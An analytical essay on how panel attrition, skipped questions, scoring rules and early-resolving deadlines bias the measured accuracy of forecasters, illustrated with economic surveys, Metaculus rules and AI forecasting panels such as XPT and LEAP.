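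Economists disagree about how much forecasters differ in ability. Clements cites D'Agostino, McQuinn and Whelan, who concluded that apparent differences in the accuracy of point forecasts may be illusory. Rich and Tracy (2021), in *All Forecasters Are Not the Same*, found systematic differences among participants in a similar survey by the European Central Bank. An individual fixed effect allows for such differences by absorbing each person's usual accuracy. With it included, β measures how a leaver's last forecast compares with the same person's earlier ones.

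The gap in current-quarter GDP forecasts remained after this change, but the gap in inflation histograms did not. The inflation gap fell from 0.166 to 0.068 in second-quarter surveys and from 0.117 to just below zero in fourth-quarter surveys.

The people who left may have been persistently weak at forecasting inflation, which fits the result better than the idea that they were no worse than those who stayed. Suppose one member always has an error of 0.30 while everyone else has 0.22. This person's last forecast is no worse than their earlier ones, so the fixed effect removes the gap completely. But the panel's average error still falls when they leave, so the surviving panel looks better than the original.

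The GDP gap remained, which suggests that people forecast worse than usual just before they left. Clements mentions that someone who plans to leave may put in less effort. Consistent with this, the gap fell from 0.088 to 0.041 when Clements counted each leaver's last two surveys instead of only the last, which implies that their forecasts one survey earlier were about average. These findings are tentative, however, because the GDP gap was no longer statistically significant once Clements allowed a person's errors to carry over from one quarter to the next.

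Even taken at face value, the gap has little effect on the panel's average error in a single quarter. When 1.4 of 39 forecasters leave, the average squared error for current-quarter GDP falls by less than 2 per cent. But if a panel lost 25 per cent of its members without replacing them, and those members would have remained as inaccurate as the gap implies, its average error would fall by more than 10 per cent.

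### A median can move when nobody changes their mind

Turnover can mislead even when the people who leave are as accurate as those who stay, because their forecasts may differ. Suppose three people expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2035, 2045 and 2070. If the third person stops answering, the median falls from 2045 to 2040 and the mean falls from 2050 to 2040. A newspaper could report the change in the median as experts now expecting AGI five years sooner, although no one has changed their mind. The shift also doesn't show who is right, because the person who left would be the most accurate of the three if AGI arrived in 2070 and the least accurate if it arrived in 2036.

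A departure can also hide a real change. Suppose the two who stayed each move their date five years later, one from 2035 to 2040 and the other from 2045 to 2050. The published median is 2045 in both waves, so opinion looks stable. Comparing only the two people who answered both times shows the change, since their median rose from 2040 to 2045.

Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2011), in *Assessing the temporal variation of macroeconomic forecasts*, documented this problem in the US survey and warned against the usual practice of tracking its average over time. They recommended following each individual's forecasts instead or, if an average is necessary, taking it over a group with fixed membership. LEAP's matched panel is such a group. Clements quotes their view that analysts could ignore turnover only if organisers recruited at random from a stable population and taking part was unrelated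 to what people believed. Engelberg et al. saw no evidence for either condition.

Measures of uncertainty have the same weakness. More than 130 people have contributed to the European Central Bank's survey since it began, and over half of them take part irregularly. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (Johnson, Luciani and colleagues, 2026) points out that the combined forecast can widen or narrow only because someone with unusual views has joined or left. Participation is least stable in periods of economic stress, when central banks most need to know whether uncertainty has really risen.

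Attrition can also make opinions about AI appear to shift. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026), a study of AI in museums, began with 23 participants in 2023 and had 19 left in 2026. The only two collection researchers withdrew before the 2025 interviews, and one of them had strongly resisted AI. Resistance seemed to soften in the later interviews, perhaps partly because this person had left.

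Who stays on LEAP's panel could affect the outcome of one of its questions. In the eighth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that AGI exists. If the panelists slowest to agree leave first, the panel will reach that majority sooner, even if the technology is no different.

### Why active forecasters tend to be more accurate

People who take part more often usually forecast better. Johnson and colleagues found that forecasters who answered the European Central Bank's survey in a larger share of quarters made smaller errors. Timing could explain some of this, because anyone who took part only in turbulent years would have large errors regardless of skill. For their main analysis, Johnson and colleagues kept the 16 forecasters with the most submissions, which is sensible for testing a method that needs long histories. But those 16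 are probably better than the typical contributor, given the link between participation and accuracy.

Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 participants in geopolitical tournaments who made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 events over two years. Those who deliberated longer and updated their forecasts more often were more accurate. Mellers and colleagues had also expected accuracy to rise with the number of questions a person tried, but they do not list it among the key predictors. Care with each question may therefore matter more than the number answered. Participants had to complete about two hours of tests to enter, so the least committed people were probably missing from the start.

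One explanation is that skilled people stay, perhaps because they enjoy forecasting more or because the same conscientiousness makes them both accurate and reliable. This explanation requires lasting differences in skill, and Mellers and colleagues found that skill was surprisingly consistent over time. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) attribute roughly 10 per cent of their team's advantage over rival research programmes to recruiting and retaining better forecasters. Their team, the Good Judgment Project, won the IARPA tournament that produced the first superforecasters. Retention alone must account for less than 10 per cent of the advantage unless recruitment contributed nothing.

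Practice could produce the same pattern even if skill had no influence on who stayed. The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned people to training in probabilistic reasoning, and those who received it were about 10 per cent more accurate, so forecasters can improve. Whether they improve just by taking part is less clear. Clements used individual fixed effects to compare people's early forecasts with their own later ones. Their inflation forecasts seemed to improve, but slowly. Their first forecasts of GDP growth in the current quarter were more accurate than their later ones, which is hard to explain if people learn by taking part.

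Feedback might also drive weak performers out. In a tournament with a public ranking, weak forecasters see every week that they are losing, and some will quit. The US survey is anonymous, so a bad forecast there doesn't embarrass anyone publicly. Clements notes, however, that respondents may publish the same poor forecasts elsewhere under their own names and suffer for them. If feedback is the main reason weak forecasters leave, departures should cluster after scores come out, and few people should leave because of poor accuracy before any question has resolved.

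The reason leavers score worse matters because the bias depends on the scores they would have earned by staying. If they would have remained weak, losing them raises the remaining panel's average by the full amount their low scores suggest. If they only lacked practice, they would have caught up, and their scores when they left exaggerate the bias. A careless last forecast is also a poor guide to how well someone would have done had they planned to stay.

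### Why the relation could reverse for AI

A panel that forecasts AI may lose some of its best-informed members first. Researchers at leading laboratories can see results months before publication, but they are busy, and industry staff's completions in LEAP fell faster than economists'. Losing such people would make the panel less accurate if inside knowledge improves forecasts. Inside knowledge may not help, because people who work on a technology can be too confident about it.

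AI forecasters also get slower feedback. An economist learns within months whether a forecast of this quarter's growth was right, but many questions about AI take far longer to resolve, so poor forecasters have less reason to become discouraged.

Persistence is also not a reliable proxy for accuracy when comparing whole groups. The XPT's superforecasters were much more likely to finish than its biological-risk experts. Yet the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and domain experts performed about equally well overall on the questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

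If some accurate forecasters and some inaccurate ones leave, the effects on the panel's average could cancel out. Suppose a panel has 20 laboratory researchers with an average Brier score of 0.10 and 80 other people with an average of 0.15. Ten researchers, who also average 0.10, leave because they are busy. Eight of the others, who average 0.20, leave because they are doing badly. The panel's average barely changes, from 0.140 to 0.139, and the 18 leavers average 0.144. Comparing all leavers with all stayers would show almost no difference, although the panel has lost half of its best group and some of its weakest members. Showing what happened requires comparing leavers with stayers within each profession.

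No forecasting panel on AI appears to have published a comparison of leavers' and stayers' accuracy. Such a comparison is possible, because a forecast can still be scored after the forecaster has left. The XPT's organisers could compare the early forecasts of people who finished with those of people who dropped out, using the questions that have resolved. LEAP's organisers could do the same when its question about software tasks resolves at the end of 2026.

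A first attempt to test this with AI forecasters would have little statistical power. Clements got mixed results even with 96 quarters of economic outcomes. An AI panel might have just as many leavers but only a handful of resolved questions. After a year of fast progress, leavers who happened to be optimistic about AI would look skilled, and a slow year could reverse that result.

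## Skipped questions and missed rounds

Forecasters who stay in a tournament to the end can still have incomplete records, because most platforms let them choose which questions to answer and when. Some questions are so much easier than others that this choice can affect an average score more than skill does.

Suppose Ana and Ben each answer half of a tournament's 100 questions. Ana picks the 50 easy ones, such as whether a large AI company will go bankrupt within a month, and her average Brier score is 0.05. Ben picks the 50 hard ones, such as whether a particular laboratory will lead a benchmark at the end of the year, and his average is 0.20. The crowd's median forecast averages 0.04 on Ana's questions and 0.24 on Ben's, so Ben does better than the crowd and Ana does slightly worse, even though her raw score is far better than his.

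Large gaps in raw scores can arise between equally skilled people. If an event has a true probability q, someone who knows q and states it can expect a Brier score of

q(1 − q)² + (1 − q)q² = q(1 − q)

This is about 0.05 for an event with a 5 per cent chance and 0.24 for one with a 40 per cent chance.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021) work out in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that a forecaster who wants a low average, and whose average is currently p(1 − p), should skip every question with a true probability between p and 1 − p, even if they know that probability exactly. For Ana, p is about 5 per cent, so she should avoid any event with a chance between 5 and 95 per cent. Any forecast between 22 and 78 per cent would hurt her average whether or not the event occurred, because it would score worse than 0.05 (the square root of 0.05 is about 0.22). Many of the questions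 about AI that people most want answered fall in that range.

### Scoring against the crowd

One remedy is to subtract the crowd's score on the same questions from each forecaster's score. Ana's relative score is then +0.01 and Ben's is −0.04, which puts Ben ahead because lower is better. The comparison is fair only if the crowd was equally skilled on both sets of questions. If specialists answered the easy questions and mostly newcomers answered the hard ones, Ben may be ahead because he was compared with weaker forecasters.

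People still have a reason to skip questions if the ranking uses their average relative score. Sempere and Lawsen show that they should answer only when they expect to improve their existing average. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 5 per cent chance and Ben, whose average is −0.04, knows it will not happen. If he answers zero, he scores 0 against the crowd's 0.0025. His relative score of −0.0025 is the best anyone could get on that question, but it would worsen his average by pulling it towards zero, so he does better to skip the question.

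Adding up relative scores instead of averaging them reverses the incentive. A skipped question adds nothing to the total, so you gain by answering whenever you expect to beat the benchmark. If the benchmark is the average score of the other participants, someone who knows nothing about the subject can match or beat it by copying their average forecast. Suppose two people give an event chances of 20 and 60 per cent. If it happens, they score 0.64 and 0.16, an average of 0.40, while a copier who says 40 per cent scores 0.36. If it does not happen, they average 0.20 and the copier scores 0.16. Either way, the copier beats the average by 0.04. Sempere and Lawsen point out that copiers seldom update their forecasts, which makes the crowd's forecast slower to respond to news.

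### Filling gaps and requiring answers

Organisers can also fill in the missing answers. Metaculus (2022) describes a tournament rule that treated anyone without a forecast as if they had entered the crowd's median. Under a similar rule, Ana gets her own 0.05 on the easy questions and the crowd's 0.24 on the hard ones, an average of 0.145. Ben gets 0.04 and 0.20, an average of 0.12, and leads again.

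This assumes both would have matched the crowd on the questions they skipped. If Ben is overconfident and would have scored 0.10 on the easy questions, his average should be 0.15. Ana would then be ahead, provided she would have matched the crowd on the hard ones. The assumption also makes weak forecasters look better than they are, because the median forecast is more accurate than most of the people who contribute to it.

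Metaculus calculated that a bot copying the median forecast on every question would have come first in one of its tournaments, winning about 15 per cent of the prize money. Metaculus already scaled prizes by coverage, the share of a question's lifetime for which a person had a forecast. To stop copiers, it began hiding the median at the start of each question and counting coverage only during that period. In its example with a $1,000 prize pool, the bot won $68 when coverage counted throughout and nothing when coverage counted only while the median was hidden. A smarter bot could enter 50 per cent during the hidden period and copy the median afterwards. Metaculus estimated that hiding the median for 20 to 30 per cent of each question's duration would have left even this bot in the bottom half of two past tournaments.

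Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020) apply a harsher rule in *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*. They give every unanswered day the worst possible score, which is 2 on the version of the Brier scale that adds up both outcomes. Answering 50 per cent scores 0.5, so nobody gains by not answering. But the resulting ranking reflects diligence as well as judgement. A person who answered half the questions perfectly and skipped the rest would average 1, twice the error of someone who said 50 per cent every time.

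Schuler and colleagues were trying to fix a timing problem on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Its score compares people with the crowd on each day they have a forecast in place. In their example, two people give a 25 per cent chance to an event that happens. The one who held the forecast for two days gets a penalty of 0.5, while the one who entered it on the second day gets 0.25, despite having more time to learn. Anyone who expects to do badly therefore gains by waiting.

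Some organisers rank only people who have answered a minimum number of questions. Metaculus tested this while designing the rankings it introduced in 2023. When it ranked everyone by their average, the top places went to people who had answered fewer than five questions and been very lucky. With a minimum of 30, they went to people who had answered between 30 and 40, and the winners were different when Metaculus changed the minimum. A minimum also ignores which questions people answered, so Ana would qualify with her 50 easy ones. Anyone with a good average also has a reason to stop answering once they reach the minimum.

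If everyone had to answer every question, Ana's and Ben's raw Brier scores would be comparable. But in the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, counting only complete records would have excluded at least 95 per cent of the field. Reluctant participants can also meet the requirement by entering 50 per cent or copying someone else, and some may leave the tournament. The requirement works only if people take as much care over compulsory answers as over the ones they choose to give. A compromise is to make a small set of questions compulsory and compare people on those.

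### Metaculus's current rules

Metaculus now combines several of these remedies. According to its *Scores FAQ*, its scores start from the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability a person gave to the actual outcome. A Peer score is 100 times the average difference between one person's log score and everyone else's on the same question, so higher is better. If three people give 80, 50 and 20 per cent to an event that happens, their Peer scores are +93, +22 and −115. Peer scores on a question always sum to zero, so the average participant scores zero on easy and hard questions alike. Metaculus averages each person's score over the question's whole lifetime and counts the time before their first forecast as zero.

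Metaculus ranks people in a tournament by the sum of their Peer scores, with zero for every question they skipped, and awards prizes in proportion to the square of that sum. Suppose one forecaster answers all 100 questions and averages +10, while another answers 40 and averages +20. Their totals are 1,000 and 800, so the first wins 56 per cent more money despite being less accurate per question. Metaculus squares the totals to encourage people to answer every question and to do so early.

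Scoring a skipped question as zero treats the person as if they had done as well as the average participant. Filling the gap with the crowd's median is more generous, because the median usually beats the average participant. A zero still helps weak forecasters, because anyone who expects a negative score on a question can avoid it by not answering. Copying the crowd usually scores a little better than leaving a blank, which is why many tournament questions still hide the crowd's forecast for a period.

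Metaculus also ranks people by Peer Accuracy across the whole site. According to Metaculus' *Medals FAQ*, this is the sum of a person's Peer scores divided by the sum of their coverage, where full coverage of one question counts as 1. Total coverage below 30 counts as 30. Someone who averages +60 on five questions with full coverage therefore gets 300/30, or +10, and ranks below someone who averages +15 on 60 questions.

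Dividing by coverage removes a penalty for joining a question late. For example, a forecaster who has averaged +20 on 40 questions with full coverage might join another question halfway through and maintain a Peer score of +20 from then on. Averaged over the question's whole lifetime, that score becomes +10. Before 2024, Metaculus divided the total score by the number of questions, so the forecaster's average would have dropped to 810/41, or 19.8. The current rule divides by total coverage, so the average is 810/40.5, or 20.

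Peer Accuracy is still an average, so a forecaster averaging +20 can expect to lower their score by answering a question on which they expect +10. Metaculus acknowledged this incentive to skip questions when it introduced the ranking. It considered letting people decide, before their first forecast on a question, whether that question would count.

People can also gain by choosing when to answer. Forecasts remain in place until their owners change them, so someone who answers just after an AI company publishes new test results competes against people who have not yet seen the results. Metaculus can remove this advantage with a spot score, which uses only the forecast each person had in place at a set time, usually when the crowd's forecast becomes visible. Spot scores do not stop people from choosing favourable questions.

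Baseline Accuracy, another site-wide ranking, adds up scores measured against chance instead of against other people. It favours people who answer many questions and would suit Ana well. On a yes-or-no question, someone who knows the true probability can expect a score of about +71 if the event has a 5 per cent chance and only +3 if it has a 40 per cent chance. Metaculus's older points system also favoured answering many questions. Sempere and Lawsen found that at least one of its ten highest-ranked forecasters had done worse per question than the crowd. A high place on Metaculus can therefore mean different things depending on the ranking.

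### Estimating difficulty and ability together

Psychologists face a similar problem when students take different versions of a test. They use item response models, which estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each person together. A simple version for forecasting is

y_ij = b_j − c × ln(t_ij) + a_j θ_i + e_ij

Here y_ij is the accuracy of person i's forecast on question j, with higher values being better. The person's ability is θ_i, which is zero for an average forecaster. The number of days left before the question resolves is t_ij, and c measures how much harder forecasting becomes when more time remains. The question's easiness, b_j, is the accuracy an average forecaster would achieve one day before resolution. The discrimination, a_j, measures how strongly ability affects accuracy on that question, and e_ij covers luck and everything else.

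An analyst can compare Ana, who answered only easy questions, with Ben, who answered only hard ones, if someone else answered both. Suppose Cara's Brier score averages 0.04 on the easy questions and 0.24 on the hard ones, everyone answers at the same time, and a_j is 1 throughout. Cara's ability is the same in both sets, so the hard questions must add about 0.20 to a score. Ana did 0.01 worse than Cara on the easy questions and Ben did 0.04 better than Cara on the hard ones, so Ben is ahead of Ana by 0.05. If nobody had answered both sets, the analyst could not tell whether Ana was skilled or her questions were easy.

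The model improves on subtracting the crowd's score because it adjusts for who answered each question, so a question does not look easy just because mostly strong forecasters answered it and scored well. It also allows skill to matter more on some questions than on others. If a_j were 2 on the hard questions, Ben's advantage over Cara would imply a difference in ability of only 0.02.

In *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues developed such models for geopolitical tournaments, where people forecast different events at different times. Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017) then adapted the approach to scoring rules like the Brier score in *An IRT forecasting model*. They report that ability estimates from the first three years of the Good Judgment Project tournament predicted forecasters' fourth-year Brier scores better than their earlier Brier scores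 did.

Part of the gain from using a fuller model to predict accuracy comes from adjusting for when people made their forecasts. In 2018, IARPA ran a follow-up tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, in which volunteers could choose freely among 188 questions and answered 14 on average. Researchers on one competing team used results from the first 80 questions to resolve, along with test scores and personal characteristics, to predict accuracy on the rest. When they adjusted past accuracy only for question difficulty, they explained 34 per cent of the variation between forecasters. Adjusting for timing as well raised this to 41 per cent, and a full item response model raised it to 57 per cent. On separate questions they had not used to fit the models, however, adjusting for difficulty and timing did about as well as the full model.

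These methods need many resolved questions. When fewer than 40 had resolved, the number of forecasts a volunteer had made predicted their later accuracy better than their estimated ability did. The XPT's four resolved questions on AI progress are far too few to estimate anyone's ability this way.

Item response models can also change the apparent result of an experiment. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* uses one to reanalyse the Good Judgment Project's data and challenges the conclusion that training and teamwork improved forecasting ability. The gain in accuracy after training may therefore partly reflect something other than improved ability.

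Item response models still fail if people skip questions that are hard for them in particular. Skipping questions that are hard for everyone does no harm, because the model adjusts for difficulty. Suppose Dana would beat the crowd by 0.03 on 20 questions and lose to it by 0.09 on another ten. Over all 30, she would be 0.01 worse than the crowd. If she recognises her weak subjects and skips those ten, her record shows only the 0.03 advantage and the model rates her above average. The skipped scores are missing not at random, and they can't be inferred from the scores she did earn.

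Forecasters' choice of questions may itself be informative. In *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017) ask whether good and bad forecasters choose questions differently and whether analysts could use the difference to estimate ability. For example, if Dana answers questions about AI benchmarks but never about AI regulation, that pattern might help an analyst judge her ability. But she could be skipping the regulation questions because she lacks confidence, interest or time, and only a lack of confidence suggests that she would do badly on them.

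### Missed rounds in economic surveys

In repeated surveys, people often miss a round and return later. In 2020, 49 people contributed to the four rounds of the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, and together they missed about a quarter of the forecasts they could have made. Bürgi notes that such gaps are not fully random.

Missing forecasts can make a forecaster look biased. Economists have often found that individual forecasters' errors lean in one direction, and have debated whether the cause is irrationality or a deliberate preference for erring on the safer side. Bürgi (2017), in *Bias, rationality and asymmetric loss functions*, found that the pattern of missing forecasts explains much of the apparent bias, so neither explanation is needed for that part.

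For example, suppose everyone's growth forecasts are one point too high in four recession quarters and half a point too low in eight normal quarters. Anyone who answers all 12 has an average error of zero. Someone who misses the recession quarters has an average error of −0.5 and looks like a pessimist. Someone who misses four of the normal quarters has an average error of +0.25 and looks like an optimist. On an AI panel, a person who happened to miss the rounds before a burst of unexpected progress could look less sceptical about AI than colleagues with the same views.

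Bürgi compared several ways of filling the gaps, using forecasts that economists gave to Bloomberg and *The Wall Street Journal* between 2002 and 2015. He deleted 10 per cent of the forecasts at random, filled them in by each method and checked the results against the originals, repeating this 100 times. The method he derived as theoretically optimal uses how far each person usually stands from the group:

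filled forecast = group average now + β × (person's last forecast − group average then)

β is the share of the person's earlier disagreement that tends to persist. Suppose someone forecast growth of 3.0 per cent for a particular quarter when the group average was 2.4. If the average has since fallen to 2.0 and β is 0.5, the filled forecast is 2.3 per cent. Repeating the person's last answer would give 3.0, and using the group average would give 2.0.

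The table shows the typical difference (root mean squared) between filled-in and original forecasts of US growth in the Bloomberg survey, in percentage points. Some methods could not fill in every missing forecast, so Bürgi used the group average for the rest.

| Method | Current quarter | Two quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Group average | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Person's last forecast | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Group average plus usual disagreement | 0.20 | 0.19 |
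| Forecast of the most similar participant | 0.25 | 0.27 |

The theoretically optimal method came closest, but it was only slightly better than the group average. Repeating the last forecast did badly for the current quarter, probably because it ignores recent news. Leaving the gaps blank distorted how much forecasts varied and how closely forecasters agreed. It also assumes that the missing forecasts would have resembled the rest. In *Forecast Combination With Entry and Exit of Experts*, Capistrán and Timmermann (2008) fill the gaps with a more elaborate iterative procedure called the EM algorithm.

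Another survey can sometimes provide a better substitute for a missing forecast. Bürgi matched forecasters across the two surveys by the similarity of their forecasts and estimated that at least half of the participants overlapped. Using the forecast of the closest match in either survey worked best for current-quarter growth after 2009. Organisers of an AI panel could check whether a participant who missed a round had published a forecast elsewhere.

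Bürgi's tests cannot show what happens when people stay silent because of what they would have said. In the main test he chose the gaps at random. In another he kept the real pattern of gaps but shuffled the forecasts among participants, which broke any link between a person's silence and their opinion. An estimate of a missing forecast also cannot account for private knowledge that would have changed the person's answer. If an AI researcher skips a round because a confidential result has changed their mind, their past disagreement with the group is a poor guide to the missing forecast.

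## Judging forecasters before all their questions have resolved

Someone who answers every question in every round still has an incomplete record until the last question resolves. Many questions about AI ask whether something will happen before a deadline, often years away. These questions can resolve yes as soon as the event happens but can't resolve no until the deadline. Until then, the record includes events that have already happened and leaves out those that will happen later or not at all.

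Lehmann calls this the surprisingly-early bias. He uses "surprisingly" in a technical sense, so an event that was 99.9 per cent likely to happen early still counts. Forecasters do nothing to cause this bias, and it would remain even if everyone answered every question and nobody left.

### One hundred milestones

Suppose there are 100 independent AI milestones. Each has a 50 per cent chance of happening within 15 years, at a constant yearly rate. The chance that any one of them happens in the first two years is

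1 − 0.5^(2/15) = 8.8 per cent

Suppose each of 100 milestones has a 50 per cent chance of happening by its deadline. After two years, about nine have happened and none has failed. On those nine, an optimist who gave every milestone a 90 per cent chance has a Brier score of 0.01, where lower is better, and a perfect forecaster who gave each 50 per cent scores 0.25. Over all 100 milestones, the optimist's expected score is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.41 and the perfect forecaster's is still 0.25, so the early scores rank the two in the wrong order.

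A sceptic who gave each milestone a 10 per cent chance can also expect to score 0.41 over all 100, so the optimist and the sceptic are equally bad. But the sceptic scores 0.81 on the first nine and looks hopeless.

Waiting a few more years does not help. After 14 years, about 48 milestones have happened, none has failed, and the optimist's score is still 0.01. A year later, about 50 milestones fail on the same day, and the score jumps to about 0.41.

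### How large the bias is on Metaculus

Lehmann simulated 100,000 independent events, each with its own random timing and deadline. Each forecast gave the exact probability that the event would happen by its deadline. He measured calibration at ten points in time. At the first nine, events had happened more often than the forecasts implied. The forecasts looked well calibrated only at the tenth, when every deadline had passed.

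He also examined 435,259 forecasts by 12,795 people on Metaculus, covering all 2,018 yes-or-no events with verified outcomes in August 2024. Only 35 of them had deadlines after that month. One was the Taliban's capture of the presidential palace in Kabul, which happened about five years before the question's deadline in September 2026. For a given forecast, including these 35 events raised the observed frequency of events by 1.47 percentage points.

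The shift could only have been upwards, because all 35 events had happened, so only its size is informative. If 30 per cent of the other events happened, adding these 35 would raise the overall share by 1.2 points. The effect was small because nearly all the deadlines had passed. It could be much larger for a set of AI questions with deadlines in 2030 or 2040.

### Why open-ended questions attract inflated forecasts

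Early scoring also gives people a reason to exaggerate. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, consider a forecaster who receives a score as soon as the outcome is known and prefers rewards sooner. A high forecast pays off quickly if the event comes early, while a low one pays off only at the deadline. For the Brier score, the forecast that serves this person best is

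G = (p + e × r) / (1 + e × r)

Here p is the probability the person believes, e is the chance that the event comes early, and r is the extra value they place on an early reward. If p is 50 per cent, e is 20 per cent and r is 0.5, the best forecast is 54.5 per cent. The exaggeration disappears if the event cannot come early or if the person places no extra value on an early reward.

Hoga and Lehmann looked for this pattern on Metaculus by comparing 775 events with fixed dates, such as elections, with 798 that could happen at any time before a deadline. They used only questions whose deadlines had passed, which removes the bias from events that happen surprisingly early. When forecasters gave a 25 per cent chance, 23.2 per cent of the fixed-date events happened, but only 17.1 per cent of the open-ended ones did. The difference remained after they balanced the two groups by topic and compared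 each forecaster's open-ended forecasts with their own fixed-date ones.

Impatience is a plausible cause, but a general tendency to expect change too soon would produce the same pattern. Only 2 to 3 per cent of the forecasts were about AI, so the gap may be larger or smaller for AI forecasts.

Whatever the cause, these forecasts were too high, and the surprisingly-early bias makes forecasts look too low, so the two errors can cancel out in a published record. If early scoring raised the observed frequency of those open-ended events from 17 to 25 per cent, the inflated forecasts would appear calibrated.

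Public attention can create a similar incentive. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that when people evaluate forecasts only after an extreme event, even calibrated forecasts look too cautious. Forecasters who expect this have a reason to exaggerate, because nobody will evaluate their forecasts if the event doesn't happen.

### What the resolved XPT questions show

In the XPT's first accuracy report, domain experts did better than superforecasters on all four AI questions compared. The table shows the probability each group gave to each actual outcome, using the Forecasting Research Institute's figures. The three benchmarks tested competition mathematics (MATH), knowledge across many subjects (MMLU) and comprehension of long texts (QuALITY).

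| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the benchmark questions, forecasters predicted the best score by a set date. These questions would have resolved whether progress was fast or slow, so the bias toward events that happen surprisingly early does not affect them. For the Olympiad question, forecasters predicted the year in which AI would win gold. If no system had reached gold level by mid-2025, that question would still have been open and probably would not have counted in the comparison. Including it therefore makes both groups look slower to anticipate progress than a fair sample of questions would.

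However, the experts still lead without the Olympiad. They gave the remaining outcomes an average probability of 30.0 per cent, about two and a half times the superforecasters' 12.2 per cent.

This advantage did not extend to technology in general. On climate questions, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. A forecaster who habitually expected rapid change would have seemed insightful on the AI questions, even though the same habit would have led to overestimates on the climate questions.

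The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 resolved questions, and individual forecasters in them did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the rules' success partly to questions about unlikely events that did not happen and quantities that change slowly. Short deadlines favor the no-change rule because most unlikely events will not happen within two or three years. The groups could therefore be about equally accurate on this mix of questions and still differ in how accurately they forecast AI.

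The next group of XPT questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligence, will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent. The experts' forecast has the better expected Brier score if the true chance is above 5 per cent, the midpoint between the two. But the question can resolve before 2030 only if Bostrom says yes, so any early result will favour the experts.

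### LEAP's Millennium Prize forecast

One of the events LEAP asked about has come early. The median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve or help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. According to Murphy and colleagues, a quarter of the experts put the chance above 81 per cent and another quarter put it below 30 per cent.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, the company's model. Kai Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) describes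 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day.

LEAP's question will stay open until the Clay Mathematics Institute recognises a solution, but the answer is hardly in doubt. Once it resolves yes, a forecast of 60 per cent will score 0.16, while the most optimistic quarter of forecasts will score below 0.04 and the most pessimistic quarter above 0.49. If AI had solved nothing, the pessimists would not have received credit until 2040. The question therefore resembles the nine milestones that happened in the first two years.

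The early solution is still evidence in the optimists' favour. If each expert thought the yearly chance was constant over about 15 years, a forecast of 81 per cent by 2040 implies about a 13 per cent chance in the first 15 months, and a forecast of 30 per cent implies about 3 per cent. The event was therefore more than four times as likely on the optimist's view. But it would be a mistake to count this success and ignore all the other questions on which the optimists expected something that has not happened yet.

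Forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis itself were also far too late. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035. Yudkowsky adds that this was the mathematical result people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI. That makes it a better test than a breakthrough picked out afterwards, but other warning signs named in advance have yet to appear, and forecasts about them remain unscored.

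### LEAP's forecasts of software tasks

LEAP's question about software tasks has a fixed date, but low forecasts can be proved wrong sooner than high ones. The question is about the task length that METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls the 80 per cent time horizon. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.5 hours among superforecasters, 3.4 among experts and 3 among the public.

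The longest horizon so far can only rise, unless METR corrects a figure, as it did in March 2026. So the public's median forecast was already too low when METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes in May. Nobody can show that a forecast was too high until the year ends.

METR's more recent figures mostly concern the 50 per cent horizon, the task length at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR had not published an 80 per cent horizon for the newest frontier models as of October 2026.

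Two rough conversions from the 50 per cent horizon to the 80 per cent horizon give very different results. In April, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours, while the longest 80 per cent horizon of any model was 1.5 hours, an eighth as long. An eighth of 27 hours is 3.4 hours, the same as the median expert's forecast. The second conversion relies on METR's finding that the two horizons grow at similar rates. If the 80 per cent horizon doubled every 3.6 months from its May level, it would pass 8 hours in October and reach about 14 hours by the end of the year. The forecasts of 3.4 and 3.5 hours are at the bottom of this range, so they are more likely to be too low than too high.

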